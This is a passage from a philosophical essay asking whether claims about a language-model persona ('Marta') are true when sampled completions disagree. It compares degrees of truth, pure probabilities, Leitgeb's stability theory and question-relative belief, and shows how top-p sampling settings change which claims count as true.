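Even the theory's founders might not call the 0.9 a degree of truth. Edgington avoids the phrase and argues that verities are not new truth values, though *Verities and truth-values* replies that her arguments presuppose a particular, non-semantic conception of truth. In *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, Keefe (2016) says that the share of precisifications (ways of making a sentence precise) on which a sentence holds is not a degree of truth. On the view she prefers, a sentence that holds on only some precisifications is neither true nor false, and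 the share is at most useful for modelling what people believe.

Decock and Douven (2017) represent concepts spatially and derive verities from how the concepts relate to one another, which works well for vague words. A colour between pink and red, for example, lies near both. But raising the share of completions that say "Trieste" from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't put any particular Marta closer to Trieste.

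A defender can again reply that the theory is about Marta as the prompt specifies her. No single text gives this Marta a birthplace, so perhaps the claim that she comes from Gdańsk is true of her to degree 0.1. This is consistent, but it requires us to accept that a character can be from each of ten towns to a small degree. The more obvious description is that the prompt leaves her birthplace open and the model will pick one.

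### Combining the two with expected truth value

A claim like "Marta is shy" can vary in both ways at once. She may be shyer in some completions than in others, and borderline in many of them. Smith proposes a way to combine the two kinds of number. His proposal is about a person's credence, which he takes to be the expected truth value of a claim. We multiply the claim's degree of truth in each possible situation by the probability of that situation, and add up the results. With completions in place of situations and the model's probabilities in place of the person's, this becomes:

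E(A) = Σ P(y | c) × (degree of truth of A in y), over every completion y.

If "Marta is shy" is true to degree 0.8 in half of the completions and to degree 0.6 in the rest, its expected truth value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. A claim about her birthplace is true to degree 1 or 0 in every completion, so its expected truth value is P(A). If the model could produce only one completion, a claim's expected truth value would be its degree of truth in that completion.

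This arrangement avoids using many-valued logic for the lottery. Marta was born in exactly one of the ten towns in every completion, so "born in none of the ten" has degree 0 in each and averages 0. But Fine's objection still applies within a completion. Under the minimum rule, which Smith uses for "and", "Marta is shy and not shy" has degree 0.2 in the first half of the completions and 0.4 in the rest, an average of 0.3. If the degree within each completion were instead the share of reasonable ways to sharpen "shy" that make the sentence true, as Kamp would have it, the contradiction would have degree 0 throughout.

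Averaging degrees of truth across completions also fails to preserve closure under conjunction, even when a conjunction's degree in each completion is the minimum of its conjuncts' degrees. Suppose Marta is shy to degree 1 and thrifty to degree 0.8 in half of the completions, and shy to degree 0.8 and thrifty to degree 1 in the other half. Each trait has an expected truth value of 0.9, but "shy and thrifty" has degree 0.8 in every completion and so averages 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, both traits therefore count as true but their conjunction does not.

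The single number also hides a difference that matters to anyone using the persona. An expected truth value of 0.7 could describe a Marta who is moderately shy every time, or one who is painfully shy in seven conversations out of ten and not shy at all in the other three. Keefe adapts Edgington's example of someone who wants coffee and doesn't want a drink halfway between coffee and tea. That person might well accept a cup with an even chance of being coffee, though the expected truth value of "this is coffee" could be 0.5 for both drinks. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) also argues against merging the two kinds of degree, using a case in which two rational people have the same preferences and the same combined degree of belief but make different decisions.

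Smith argues that a single number can represent how strongly a person believes something, because a person has only one strength of tendency to act. For example, someone who meets a possibly dangerous dog cannot back away slowly and run screaming at the same time. Keefe replies that one action does not require one underlying number, and that people treat borderline cases in too many different ways for such a number to predict what they do.

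She objects mainly that Smith calculates a subjective state partly from objective degrees of truth. Two people who know exactly how tall Tek is may still differ in how ready they are to call him tall, but Smith's formula gives them the same degree of belief. The objection is less damaging for a persona, because we want to know what is true of Marta rather than what her readers think. But someone has to assign the 0.8 and the 0.6. If one reader calls people shy more readily than another, the two will score the same transcripts differently, and more runs will not remove the disagreement.

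### What the lottery gives us reason to accept

We can resolve the lottery paradox without accepting degrees of truth. All the arithmetic that removes the contradiction, including Edgington's rule, works equally well if we read the numbers as probabilities that claims hold in a completion. Keefe makes a similar argument about vagueness. If an explanation needs only the account of uncertainty we already have, it gives us no reason to add degrees to our theory of truth.

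The view is still attractive because it lets us keep using the word "true" about Marta and puts her birthplace and her shyness on one scale. It also explains why each denial about her birthplace sounds right, since each is nearly true. Keefe objects to the same kind of explanation of the sorites. "Anyone a hundredth of an inch shorter than a tall man is tall" sounds as good as any single step down the line, but it has verity 0 on Edgington's theory, so a claim can seem true without being nearly true. This objection carries less weight for Marta, because "Whichever of the ten towns you pick, she was not born there" also has degree 0, and nobody who knows that she comes from one of the ten finds it plausible. Degrees therefore explain the lottery better than they explain the sorites, but plain probabilities explain the lottery just as well. The strongest case for degrees of truth about a persona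 comes from traits like shyness, and that case does not depend on the lottery.

### When someone has to answer yes or no

Degrees also leave a practical problem when a claim has to be recorded as yes or no. Suppose a game studio keeps a database of facts about Marta, with one yes-or-no field for each of the ten towns and another for whether she comes from any of them. If the studio enters "yes" for every claim with a share of at least 0.9 and "no" for every claim whose denial has such a share, it records "no" for each town and "yes" in the last field. Kyburg's contradiction returns for the reason Buntine gives, which is that the entries no longer record how far each one falls short.

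The studio could apply the minimum and maximum rules before its cut-off. The last field would then be "no", which is consistent with the other ten but wrong about every conversation players will have. The studio could instead require degree 1, which amounts to supertruth, and leave the ten town fields blank. Or it could calculate the degree of each compound claim from the completions and apply the cut-off only at the end. Like Kyburg, it could not then combine its own entries.

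Another option is to draw one completion at random and copy every answer from it. The entries would be consistent and closed under conjunction, and Marta would have a birthplace. This corresponds to the voting rule that copies one fixed voter, and it works because it ignores the degrees after the draw. If the draw gives Valparaíso, the database would list that as Marta's birthplace, although the claim was true only to degree 0.1.

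## Speaking only of probabilities

The game studio's trouble starts when it turns probabilities into yes-or-no entries, so it could keep the probabilities instead. On this view, where the context leaves something about Marta unspecified, there is no plain truth about it, only a probability distribution over what she will say. She is a cook, because that is in her prompt, but all we can say about her birthplace is that she names each of the ten towns in one completion out of ten.

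### Jeffrey's case against acceptance

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held this view about science. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) replies to an argument by Richard Rudner, who assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that it is probable enough, and that threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgments. Jeffrey replied that there is no single answer to how bad a mistake would be, so a scientist's job cannot be to accept hypotheses and is instead to assign probabilities to them.

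Suppose tests on samples of polio vaccine and roller-skate ball bearings find no active virus and no faulty bearings, and make it equally probable that each whole batch is good. We might use the bearings and throw away the vaccine, because bad vaccine does more harm. But the hypothesis that the vaccine is free of active virus does not specify who will receive it. As Jeffrey points out, it could be meant for pet monkeys, and the same probability might be high enough for monkeys and too low for children. So we cannot properly ask whether to accept the hypothesis until we know what action depends on it, and by then we can ask directly whether to take that action. Kyburg let the threshold rise with the stakes, but Jeffrey concluded from much the same facts that there should be no threshold.

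Jeffrey comes close to saying that all-or-nothing belief either doesn't exist or doesn't matter. Not everyone who shares his view of decisions goes that far. Lance, in *Subjective Probability and Acceptance*, contrasts him with Patrick Maher, Mark Kaplan and Ronald de Sousa, who give acceptance no role in rational decisions but still need it for assessing theories and claims to knowledge. Jeffrey was more cautious in 1956, when he presented his position as where Rudner's argument leads, not as a fully satisfactory one.

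### How the lottery disappears

Kyburg's paradox needs a step from "this has probability 0.9" to "this is true" or "I accept this". Without that step, there are no accepted claims to join with "and". An observer can have a credence of 0.9 in each of the ten denials about Marta's birthplace, 1 in the claim that she comes from one of the ten towns, and 0 in the claim that all ten denials hold. These twelve credences are consistent because they all come from one probability distribution.

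The preface paradox can be handled the same way. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey borrows a rule from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that he calls the law of small numbers: the expected number of truths in a list of claims is the sum of their probabilities. For the ten denials the sum is 9, and exactly 9 of them hold in every completion. For fifty traits that each have a probability of 0.98, the sum is 49, so we can be confident of each trait and still expect one to fail. The rule holds whether or not the traits depend on one another.

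The paradox can return for claims about probabilities, though. Suppose an engineer estimates a hundred probabilities from test runs and reports each as a fact, such as "Marta hums in between 96% and 99% of completions". If the engineer is 99% sure of each report and errors in the reports are independent, the chance that all hundred are right is about 37%. Accepting every report would recreate the preface paradox, so a strict follower of Jeffrey must hold only credences about these claims too.

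### A fact about the persona, or an attitude to it

The view has two versions. In the first, the distribution is all there is to the persona, so someone who knew the probability of every completion would know everything about Marta as the prompt specifies her. In the second, there may be further facts about Marta, but observers should hold only credences about them.

Jeffrey's argument supports only the version about observers. The vaccine either contains active virus or it doesn't, and he denies only that a scientist has to accept one or the other. To show that the distribution is all there is, we need a separate reason to think that the prompt leaves Marta's birthplace unsettled, not just unknown to us. The twenty-questions game gives one, since a regenerated reply can name a different object.

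An observer's credence can also differ from any probability the model gives. Suppose a user is 70% sure that the provider still runs a model that has Marta say "Gdańsk" in 10% of completions, and 30% sure that it runs a newer model that has her say it in 95%. The user's credence that she will say "Gdańsk" should be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.355, though neither model gives the answer that probability. After seeing many runs, the user would move towards 0.1 or 0.95. If the distribution is the whole fact, the user would then have nothing left to find out.

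It matters which claim such a credence is about. "Marta will say 'Gdańsk' when I ask her" describes a future event, and running the model will settle it. "Marta was born in Gdańsk" may describe no fact at all if nobody has asked her. A credence of 0.1 in it would then be strange, like giving odds on the contents of a box that doesn't exist. Someone who holds that there is nothing beyond the distribution should assign the 0.1 to the claim about her answer and no credence to the claim about her birthplace. If nobody ever asks, the 0.1 is a credence about what she would have said, and we need to know how a conditional like that can have a probability.

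### Probabilities without truth values

Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, argues that conditionals do not state facts. We judge "if A, then C" by supposing that A holds and asking how likely C then is. In one of her examples, 90% of the red balls in a bag have a black spot, and you didn't pick a red ball. It is 90% likely that you would have got a spotted ball if you had picked a red one, but Edgington asks whether even God could know that you would have. She thinks the 90% is not the probability of some hidden fact. This view is separate from her theory that statements with vague words can be true to a degree.

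Determinism would not supply the missing fact. Even if the laws of nature fix everything that happens, supposing that you picked a red ball doesn't determine how your hand would have moved. Similarly, supposing that a user asked Marta about her birthplace in yesterday's conversation doesn't determine the wording of the question or where in the conversation it came, and changing either can change her answer. The log of that conversation therefore may not settle what she would have said, even though the procedure that draws her tokens is usually deterministic once the software has chosen a starting number.

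Edgington compares "if" with "most". We can't restate "most sailors speak Polish" as a claim about most things in general, because the word "sailors" restricts which things we count. An "if" clause restricts the possibilities in the same way, so, she argues, no single claim has a probability that always equals the conditional probability of C given A.

She also objects to setting a threshold for the truth of conditionals, partly because of the lottery. Another of her reasons applies even to a single claim. Suppose t is 0.9 and a user knows that Marta would say "Gdańsk" with probability 0.95. The user then knows that, under the rule, it is true that Marta would say it, and so should be certain that she would. But the user is only 95% sure. If the probability were 0.85, the user would have to be certain that the conditional is not true, while thinking it 85% likely. Edgington adds that "if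 you had tossed the coin n times, you would have got at least one head" would have to become true suddenly at some value of n. With a threshold of 0.99, it becomes true at n = 7.

Edgington admits that giving up truth creates problems. We can no longer define a good argument as one that preserves truth, and we have no ready-made theory of conditionals inside longer sentences.

### Hájek's reply, and what running the model settles

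Hájek doubts that numbers attached to claims without truth values are probabilities. Under the addition rule, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities when A and B are incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true. Claims without truth values cannot be true, so it is unclear what the rule means for them.

He also asks why anyone's credences in such claims should obey the rules of probability. The three usual arguments are these:

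- Betting. Someone whose credences break the rules will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.
- Calibration. Of the claims to which we give a credence of 0.9, nine in ten should turn out true. Credences that break the rules match such frequencies less well than some set of credences that obeys them.
- Accuracy. If we count truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, credences that break the rules are always further from the truth than some set that obeys them.

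Each argument assumes that the claims turn out true or false. Edgington could answer with conditional bets, which lapse if the "if" clause is false. But suppose we know that nobody tossed a fair die at noon. The probability that it would have landed above 1 is 5/6, yet a bet on that result, conditional on a toss at noon, is worth nothing because it has already lapsed. Only an imaginary earlier self, for whom the toss was still possible, could use the 5/6 to bet, and that self would suffer any losses from incoherent odds. Hájek allows that those losses might reflect badly on whoever endorses the odds, but leaves the matter open.

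We can make the "if" clause true for Marta's next answer by asking her. Suppose a user has a credence of 0.15 in each of the ten towns, and so will pay 15 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if she names that town. Ten tickets cost $1.50 and exactly one pays out, so the user actually loses 50 cents on every run. We can also check calibration by counting answers over a thousand runs, and accuracy by scoring each prediction against what she says. The addition rule makes sense too, because her possible answers exclude one another within a run. Running the model therefore fully answers Hájek's objections for claims about her next answer.

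Running the model does less to settle other claims. A run today doesn't settle a bet about what Marta would have said yesterday, although if the prompt and settings are the same, today's frequencies are the sensible odds for both days. Hájek also sees no way to say when two conditionals with different "if" clauses are incompatible, such as "asked where she was born, she would say Gdańsk" and "asked whether she was born in Trieste, she would say yes." We can test each in its own run, but two runs can't show that one answer rules out the other. There is also nothing to settle a bet on her birthplace itself, as opposed to what she says about it.

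### After Marta answers

Once Marta says "Gdańsk", her answer is part of the context, and the model computes every later probability from the longer text. Suppose she comes from Gdańsk in 10% of completions, speaks Polish in 19%, and both are true in 9.5%. After she names the town, the probability that she speaks Polish rises from 0.19 to 0.095/0.1, or 0.95. This follows from how sampling works. If a user instead adds "You were born in Gdańsk" to the prompt, the probability may differ, because that is a different context. Experiments are needed to measure how far real models keep to their earlier answers.

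Readers also have to revise their credences, often on evidence less definite than a plain answer. Jeffrey gives the example of a recording of Shakespeare that we know to be by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. The sound of the voice raises our credence in Gielgud from about 0.5 to 0.9, but few of us could say what in the voice made the difference. His formula for such cases averages the old conditional probabilities, weighted by the new credences. Suppose Marta grumbles about the winter, and this raises a reader's credence that she was born in Gdańsk from 0.1 to 0.6. She speaks Polish in 95% of the Gdańsk completions and about 10.6% of the others, so the reader's credence that she speaks it should become 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.106, or about 0.61. The formula applies if the grumble is evidence about her Polish only through what it suggests about her birthplace.

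Changes like these are awkward for threshold truth. With t at 0.9, "Marta was not born in Gdańsk" was true until she answered and false afterwards. Edgington makes a similar complaint about conditionals whose probability crosses a threshold from one day to the next, though she doesn't think it decisive. Someone who speaks only of probabilities doesn't have to say that a truth became false, only that the probability changed and this conversation's Marta now has a stated birthplace.

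### Fifty traits and a million billion numbers

The practical objection is that nobody could work with the whole distribution. Fifty yes-or-no traits can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, so a full joint distribution needs about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would take some 36 million years to write down at one per second.

The philosopher Clark Glymour defined Bayesianism, the approach to belief that Jeffrey defends, so that an ideally rational person has a probability for every sentence of interest. Jeffrey calls this a superhuman completeness and denies that his own version requires it. A person who gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8 is committed only to giving "A and B" something between 0.1 and 0.3. Jeffrey represents a state of belief by the set of all probability functions that fit the judgments the person has made, without supposing that one of them is the right one. This is reasonable,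 but it may narrow a probability very little. The joint probability of Marta's fifty traits, for example, could be anything from 0 to 0.98.

An engineer with access to the model can estimate the probability of any one combination of traits by sampling, without listing the whole distribution. A thousand completions give a standard error of at most 0.016. A player who meets Marta once in a game can't do this, and will just think that she is gruff and hates waste.

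### Plain belief as a shortcut

In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) argue that people with limited time need plain beliefs. They describe Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The Canal Street Express costs $3 and will get him to the shop in time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop there, in which case he will pay a $5 fine. His expected cost is $3 on the express and $4.50 on the Broadway train, so he takes the express.

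Renzo has ignored many things that could go wrong. If he allows for a one-in-10,000 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another, his table of outcomes doubles in size and the expected costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002. Each further yes-or-no possibility could double the table again, and he could not finish before the shop closed. He can't start by working out which possibilities are safe to ignore, because that calculation would also need shortcuts. Ross and Schroeder conclude that we must have automatic habits of treating some uncertain claims as true, and that belief consists at least partly in such habits. High stakes can override these habits. Someone who has heard that the sandwich on the right is almond butter will readily hand it to a friend, but not to a nephew with a severe peanut allergy.

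A habit of this kind is different from a high credence, since a very confident person might still include the small risk in every calculation. So a probability above the threshold isn't enough for belief, and the first premise of the lottery paradox fails. A writer can plan a scene on the basis that Marta can gut a fish without taking it for granted that she wasn't born in Gdańsk, even if there were a thousand possible towns and the claim about Gdańsk were more probable.

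But this defends believing a claim outright without showing that the claim is true, since such a belief can be a useful shortcut even when the distribution is the only fact there is. Ross and Schroeder also hold that someone who believes a claim is right if it is true and wrong if it is false. If the text has not settled what Marta can do, a writer who believes a claim about it is so far neither right nor wrong.

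Plain statements are useful for holding people to account partly because they can be wrong. Ross and Schroeder take up a point from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, that someone who only gave a false claim a probability of 0.99 can say they took no stand on it. A catering company that advertises Marta as right about nuts 99% of the time has this excuse after any single mistake, unlike a company that promised she would always be right. The excuse weakens as mistakes accumulate, because 40 mistakes in 1,000 conversations would be strong evidence that the 99% figure was wrong. The transcript records what Marta told a particular customer, so people can state that plainly on either view.

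### Deciding from probabilities and costs

Jeffrey answers the demand for plain beliefs by saying that a decision needs only probabilities and the values of the outcomes. In his example, a skater is four times as confident that the ice on a lake will hold as that it won't, and would enjoy skating as much as they would dislike a soaking. Weighted by those odds, skating scores 4 − 1 = 3, and staying on the bank scores 0. The skater should therefore try the ice, and can decide this without having to accept that it is thick enough.

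The catering company can reason the same way. Suppose Marta is right about nuts in 99% of completions, and that a staff member will check her answer for $2 and catch any mistake.

| Customer | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected cost without a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes nuts | $20 | $0.20 | Don't check |
| Is allergic to nuts | $50,000 | $500 | Check |

A check is unnecessary when Marta's accuracy is above 0.9 for the first customer and above 0.99996 for the second. These thresholds depend on the costs, and a different price for checking would change both. The company never has to decide whether "Marta's answer is right" is true.

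Many decisions also require far fewer numbers than the full distribution contains. Suppose the studio sells its game with a card listing Marta's fifty traits, each of which holds in 98% of completions, and each player's game is one completion. If the studio pays a player $10 for every trait that the game contradicts, it should expect to pay $10 a game, however the traits are connected. If it instead refunds the full price of $60 when the game contradicts even one trait, the expected refund depends on those connections. It is about $38 if the traits are independent, $1.20 if they all fail together, and $60 if no two ever fail together. Only the second policy requires the joint probability that all fifty traits hold, which is one number rather than all 10¹⁵ in the full distribution.

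Ross and Schroeder reply that every such calculation takes something for granted. The company assumed that a check costs exactly $2 and that the staff never miss a mistake. It could put probabilities on those assumptions too, but it would need further assumptions to do so, and it has to stop somewhere. Nobody with limited time can follow the strict form of Jeffrey's view, in which we accept nothing that is less than certain, but a looser form is workable. The company can assign probabilities to Marta's answers about nuts while treating its staff's reliability as settled, and reconsider that assumption if a customer falls ill after a check.

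## Replacing the fixed threshold with another test

Many people who use Marta will still want to say flatly that she keeps a clean galley, and to combine that with other things they know about her. To let them do both, we need a test for truth other than a fixed threshold.

Choosing any such test amounts to choosing a set of completions, the core, and counting a claim as true exactly when it holds throughout that set. This follows if truth is closed under conjunction, anything that follows from a truth is also true, and we are considering a finite number of claims. Joining all the truths about Marta with "and" then gives one long truth, and the core is the set of completions in which it holds. No contradiction is true as long as the core contains at least one completion.

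### Truth in every completion that counts

The simplest choice is to put every completion that counts into the core, so that truth becomes supertruth. Fine proposed the same idea for vague words, counting a sentence as true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its words precise. The counterpart for belief is the view that only maximum confidence is enough for belief, which Silva mentions as a way to escape both the lottery and preface paradoxes.

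With ten equally likely towns, it is supertrue that Marta was born in one of them, but for each town, neither the claim that she was born there nor the claim that she wasn't is supertrue. An "or" claim can therefore be true although none of its parts is. This breaks a familiar rule of logic, but it seems right for a character whose author never gave her a birthplace. The test also removes Kyburg's contradiction, because none of the ten denials counts as true.

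The difficulty is deciding which completions count. If we count everything the model could produce, even "Marta is a cook" is not true, because she is an admiral in some completions.

In practice, the software often excludes unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, a common method, ranks the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose a different model plays Marta as Portuguese. When a user asks where she was born, it names Lisbon with probability 0.56, Porto 0.18, Braga 0.12, Faro 0.06, Évora 0.05 and Coimbra 0.03. If each name is a single token and the answer contains nothing else, what is supertrue depends on p.

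| p | Towns the program keeps | Strongest supertruth about her birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lisbon | She was born in Lisbon |
| 0.9 | Lisbon, Porto, Braga, Faro | She was born in one of these four |
| 0.95 | All but Coimbra | She was born in one of these five |
| 1 | All six | She was born in one of the six |

An engineer who lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5 makes it true that Marta was born in Lisbon, without changing the model or the prompt. If ten towns are equally likely and p is 0.9, the program keeps nine and drops one. It then becomes supertrue that Marta wasn't born in the dropped town, only because of how the program breaks ties.

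The program applies the cut-off to one token at a time, so it can keep completions that are unlikely as a whole. If an answer has twenty tokens, each the most likely at its place with a probability of one half, the program keeps it at any setting of p, although the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. If Marta gives longer answers, the program may drop the word "Coimbra" but keep "a university town on the Mondego", since each word of the description may be likely enough in its place. So "Marta was not born in Coimbra" is supertrue only if the program cuts off every way of saying that she was.

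We could ignore the sampler and leave out the completions that depart from the prompt, much as Lewis selected the worlds that matter to a story. "Marta is a cook" would then be true again. But we would need a standard for what counts as a departure, and that standard would largely determine which claims the theory counts as true.

### A probability that stays high

Leitgeb, in his book *The Stability of Belief* (2017), keeps a threshold for belief but lets the probabilities determine where it can be. He starts with a list of possible outcomes, such as the six towns. A set S of outcomes is stable if its probability stays above one half whatever we learn, provided that what we learn is consistent with S:

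P(S | E) > 1/2, for every piece of information E that leaves at least one member of S possible.

To apply the theory to truth about a persona, we use a stable set as the core.

With finitely many outcomes, a set S is stable if each of its members is more probable than everything outside S combined. The news that lowers the probability of S the most rules out every member except the least likely one, w, and rules out nothing outside S. The probability of S is then P(w) / (P(w) + P(not S)), which is above one half exactly when P(w) is greater than P(not S).

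| Set | Least likely member | Everything outside | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.56 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Lisbon, Porto | 0.18 | 0.26 | No |
| Lisbon, Porto, Braga | 0.12 | 0.14 | No |
| Lisbon, Porto, Braga, Faro | 0.06 | 0.08 | No |
| All but Coimbra | 0.05 | 0.03 | Yes |
| All six | 0.03 | 0 | Yes |

We don't need to check any other sets, because a stable set must include every town that is more likely than one of its members. The set of four isn't stable. Its probability starts at 0.92, but falls to 0.06/0.14, or about 0.43, if we learn that Marta comes from Faro, Évora or Coimbra.

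Each stable set S has a threshold equal to its own probability, here 0.56, 0.97 or 1. A claim that holds throughout S is at least as probable as S, so it reaches the threshold. If a claim fails for even one member w of S, its probability is at most 1 − P(w), which is less than P(S) because w is more probable than everything outside S combined. The claims that reach the threshold are therefore exactly those that hold throughout S. Since the conjunction of any two such claims also holds throughout S, truth is closed under conjunction.

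The theory rules out setting the threshold without looking at the probabilities. At a threshold of 0.9, "not Faro", "not Évora" and "not Coimbra" all pass, with probabilities of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.97, but the claim that Marta comes from none of the three has a probability of only 0.86. For these six towns, every threshold above 0.56 and up to 0.95 breaks the rule for "and".

We still have to choose among the three stable sets. Leitgeb lets the choice depend on context, including how cautious a person wants to be. That is sensible for belief, but it has the odd result that the truth about Marta's birthplace depends on our caution. A careful choice leaves her birthplace open among five towns, while a bold one makes "Marta was born in Lisbon" true even though 44% of conversations will contradict it.

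With ten equally likely towns, a set of nine narrowly fails the check, because each member has a probability of 0.1, the same as the town left out. Only the set of all ten is stable, so none of the ten denials is true. We should expect this from Douven and Williamson's theorem about formal tests, since stability is defined entirely by logic and probability.

The verdicts also depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose Lisbon has eight parishes, and we list them separately with a probability of 0.07 each. No parish is more probable than all the outcomes outside Lisbon combined, which still total 0.44. The only stable sets are now the whole list and the list without Coimbra, so "Marta was born in Lisbon" is no longer true, although its probability is still 0.56. Dividing the towns outside a stable set makes no difference, because the check uses only their total probability.

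Traits are more of a problem than parishes because nobody has to divide them artificially. Suppose that each of Marta's traits holds in 98% of completions, independently of the others, and that we sort completions by exactly which traits they show. With 34 traits, the probability that she has all of them is 0.98³⁴, or about 0.503. That combination is a stable set, so on the bold choice it is true that she has all 34. With a 35th trait, the probability falls to about 0.493. The smallest stable set then contains every combination in which she has at least two of the traits, so no particular trait is true of her, including the 34 that were true before. This would not happen if the traits all failed in the same completions, because the combination of all 35 would then have a probability of 0.98.

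Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, discusses another awkward case, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Similarly, suppose that after each voyage there is an even chance that Marta leaves the ship for good. In 99.9% of completions she leaves within ten voyages. But she is as likely to leave after exactly the tenth voyage as to stay longer, so the set of the first ten outcomes isn't stable, and neither is the set for any other fixed number of voyages. Jovićević notes that most theories that use only probabilities permit the belief that she will leave within some fixed number of voyages, but Leitgeb's does not.

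### Answers that depend on the question

We could let the question under discussion determine how to divide up the outcomes, instead of looking for the one correct division. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, argues that to think something is to guess the answer to a question, and that the rational guess is the most probable answer, however low its probability. If several answers tie, the best guess is that one of them is right. We may also think anything that follows from the best guess together with what we are sure of.

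Holguín's example is a spy who may be hiding in any of four cities, and the same probabilities can be applied to Marta's birthplace. Suppose Marta says "Trieste" in 40% of the model's completions, and "Gdańsk", "Gdynia" and "Szczecin" in 20% each. If the question is which town she comes from, the best guess is Trieste, which implies that she comes from Italy. If the question is which country she comes from, the best guess is Poland, at 60%.

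If the ten towns are equally likely, they tie as answers to "Which town?", so no denial is true relative to that question. The denial that she was born in Gdańsk is true relative to the question "Gdańsk or not?". Each of the other denials is likewise true relative to its own question, but no single question makes all ten true. This resembles Leitgeb's solution for conditionals, in which the context limits which propositions are available.

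Holguín's theory isn't a threshold theory, even one whose threshold varies with the context. He shows this with a horse race, which we can again adapt to Marta. Suppose that in one version of a model she names Gdańsk as her birthplace with probability 0.40, Trieste with 0.35 and Porto with 0.25, and an update changes these to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The best guess changes from Gdańsk to Trieste, although Gdańsk has become more probable. But if "born in Gdańsk" passes a threshold at 0.40, it must also pass that threshold at 0.45.

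He also has an argument for closure that bears on threshold truth. It sounds wrong to say that you think one friend will be at the party and think another will, but don't think they both will, though it sounds fine to say that you have high confidence in each but not in both. Talk about characters seems to work like talk about what you think. "It's true of Marta that she's gruff, and true of her that she's thrifty, but not true of her that she's both" sounds like a contradiction, while "She's usually gruff and usually thrifty, but not usually both" sounds fine. This counts against the suggestion that "it is true of Marta that" works like "most".

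#### More cautious versions

Jovićević requires the best answer to be more probable than its rivals by some factor. If the factor is 2, the answer for the six Portuguese towns is "Lisbon", because its probability of 0.56 is more than three times Porto's 0.18. If the factor is 4, no single town qualifies. Larger groups don't help, since a group must exceed other groups of the same size by that factor, and "Lisbon or Porto" (0.74) is only about two and a half times as probable as "Porto or Braga" (0.30). We can then conclude only that Marta comes from one of the six towns.

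Jovićević proves that in this theory belief is closed under conjunction as long as the question stays the same. Closure fails only if we collect answers to different questions and forget which question each one answered. The game studio did this when it gave each town its own yes-or-no field. With a single field labelled "birthplace", the studio would have answered one question, and its answer could not have contradicted itself.

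A theory by Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow keeps a fixed threshold but applies it differently. Martin Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, explains it with 100 coin tosses. With a threshold of 0.9, an ordinary threshold test lets us believe that there will be between 42 and 58 heads, that there will be at least 44, that there will be at most 56, and that there won't be exactly 50. Goodman and Salow's theory lets us believe only the first claim and what follows from it. It ranks the answers to a question, here how many heads there will be, by probability, and excludes an answer when the probabilities of the more likely answers add up to more than the threshold. The remaining answers form the core.

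For the six towns and a threshold of 0.9, the core is Lisbon, Porto, Braga and Faro. Top-p sampling with p at 0.9 keeps the same four, because it uses nearly the same rule. The two rules differ on ties. With ten equally likely towns, Goodman and Salow exclude none, because no answer is more probable than any other, whereas the sampling program has to drop one.

Smith objects to letting justification depend on how we sort the outcomes. Suppose someone discovers a yellow dot on one side of each coin, sometimes on heads and sometimes on tails. If the question becomes how many heads and how many dots will come up, Goodman and Salow's theory no longer justifies the belief in 42 to 58 heads. If half the dots are on heads, the range widens to between 40 and 60. The dots have no effect on how the coins land, so it is hard to see why learning about them should change what anyone is justified in believing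 about heads.

#### Could truth about Marta depend on the question?

A language model's answer often depends on how we ask, but that is no evidence that truth depends on how we sort the outcomes. The theories above hold the probabilities fixed and change only the sorting, whereas changing the question can change the probabilities themselves. Jovićević gives the example of someone who can't think of an English word ending in "-mt", but agrees at once that "dreamt" does. The question changes the person's confidence. Similarly, when a user asks Marta "Are you from Poland?" instead of "Where are you from?", the context changes, and so may the probabilities of her answers.

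A defender could say that "true of Marta" depends on the question being asked, as "tall" depends on the comparison group. The same person can be tall for a child and not tall for a basketball player. But no completion has a Marta who comes from both Trieste and Poland, so the answers to "Which town?" and "Which country?" cannot both describe her.

Smith raises a further problem about action. In his example, the winning lottery ticket depends on the sequence of 100 coin tosses. On one way of sorting the sequences, I am justified in believing that my ticket will lose but not that my friend's will, which seems to make it rational to ask for a swap. On another way of sorting them, I don't have this reason to swap. But whether it is rational to ask can't depend on how someone sorts the sequences. Similarly, a studio that has to hire either an Italian or a Polish voice actor for Marta needs one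 decision, which it can make using the probabilities and costs. Relative to a question, "Trieste" is a reasonable guess about what she will say, but it is much less plausible that the question makes it true of her.

### Whether a failure would need explaining

Smith's own theory gives probability a much smaller role. (He is not the Smith who averages degrees of truth.) *What Else Justification Could Be* describes a computer that picks one of a million numbers at random when it starts. One number makes the background red, and the other 999,999 make it blue. Smith turns the computer on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about this, walks in and sees a blue screen. Smith is more likely to be right that the screen is blue, because Bruce might be hallucinating or a blue light might be shining on the screen. Yet Bruce can simply say that the screen is blue, while Smith should say only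 that it very probably is.

The difference, Smith argues, is that if Bruce is wrong, there must be some explanation for his mistake. If the screen is red because the one red number came up, nothing needs explaining, since that number was as likely as any other. Courts make a similar distinction. Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, notes that they normally won't hold someone liable on a bare statistic that makes the claim 90% likely, but will do so on eyewitness testimony of a kind that is right about 70% of the time.

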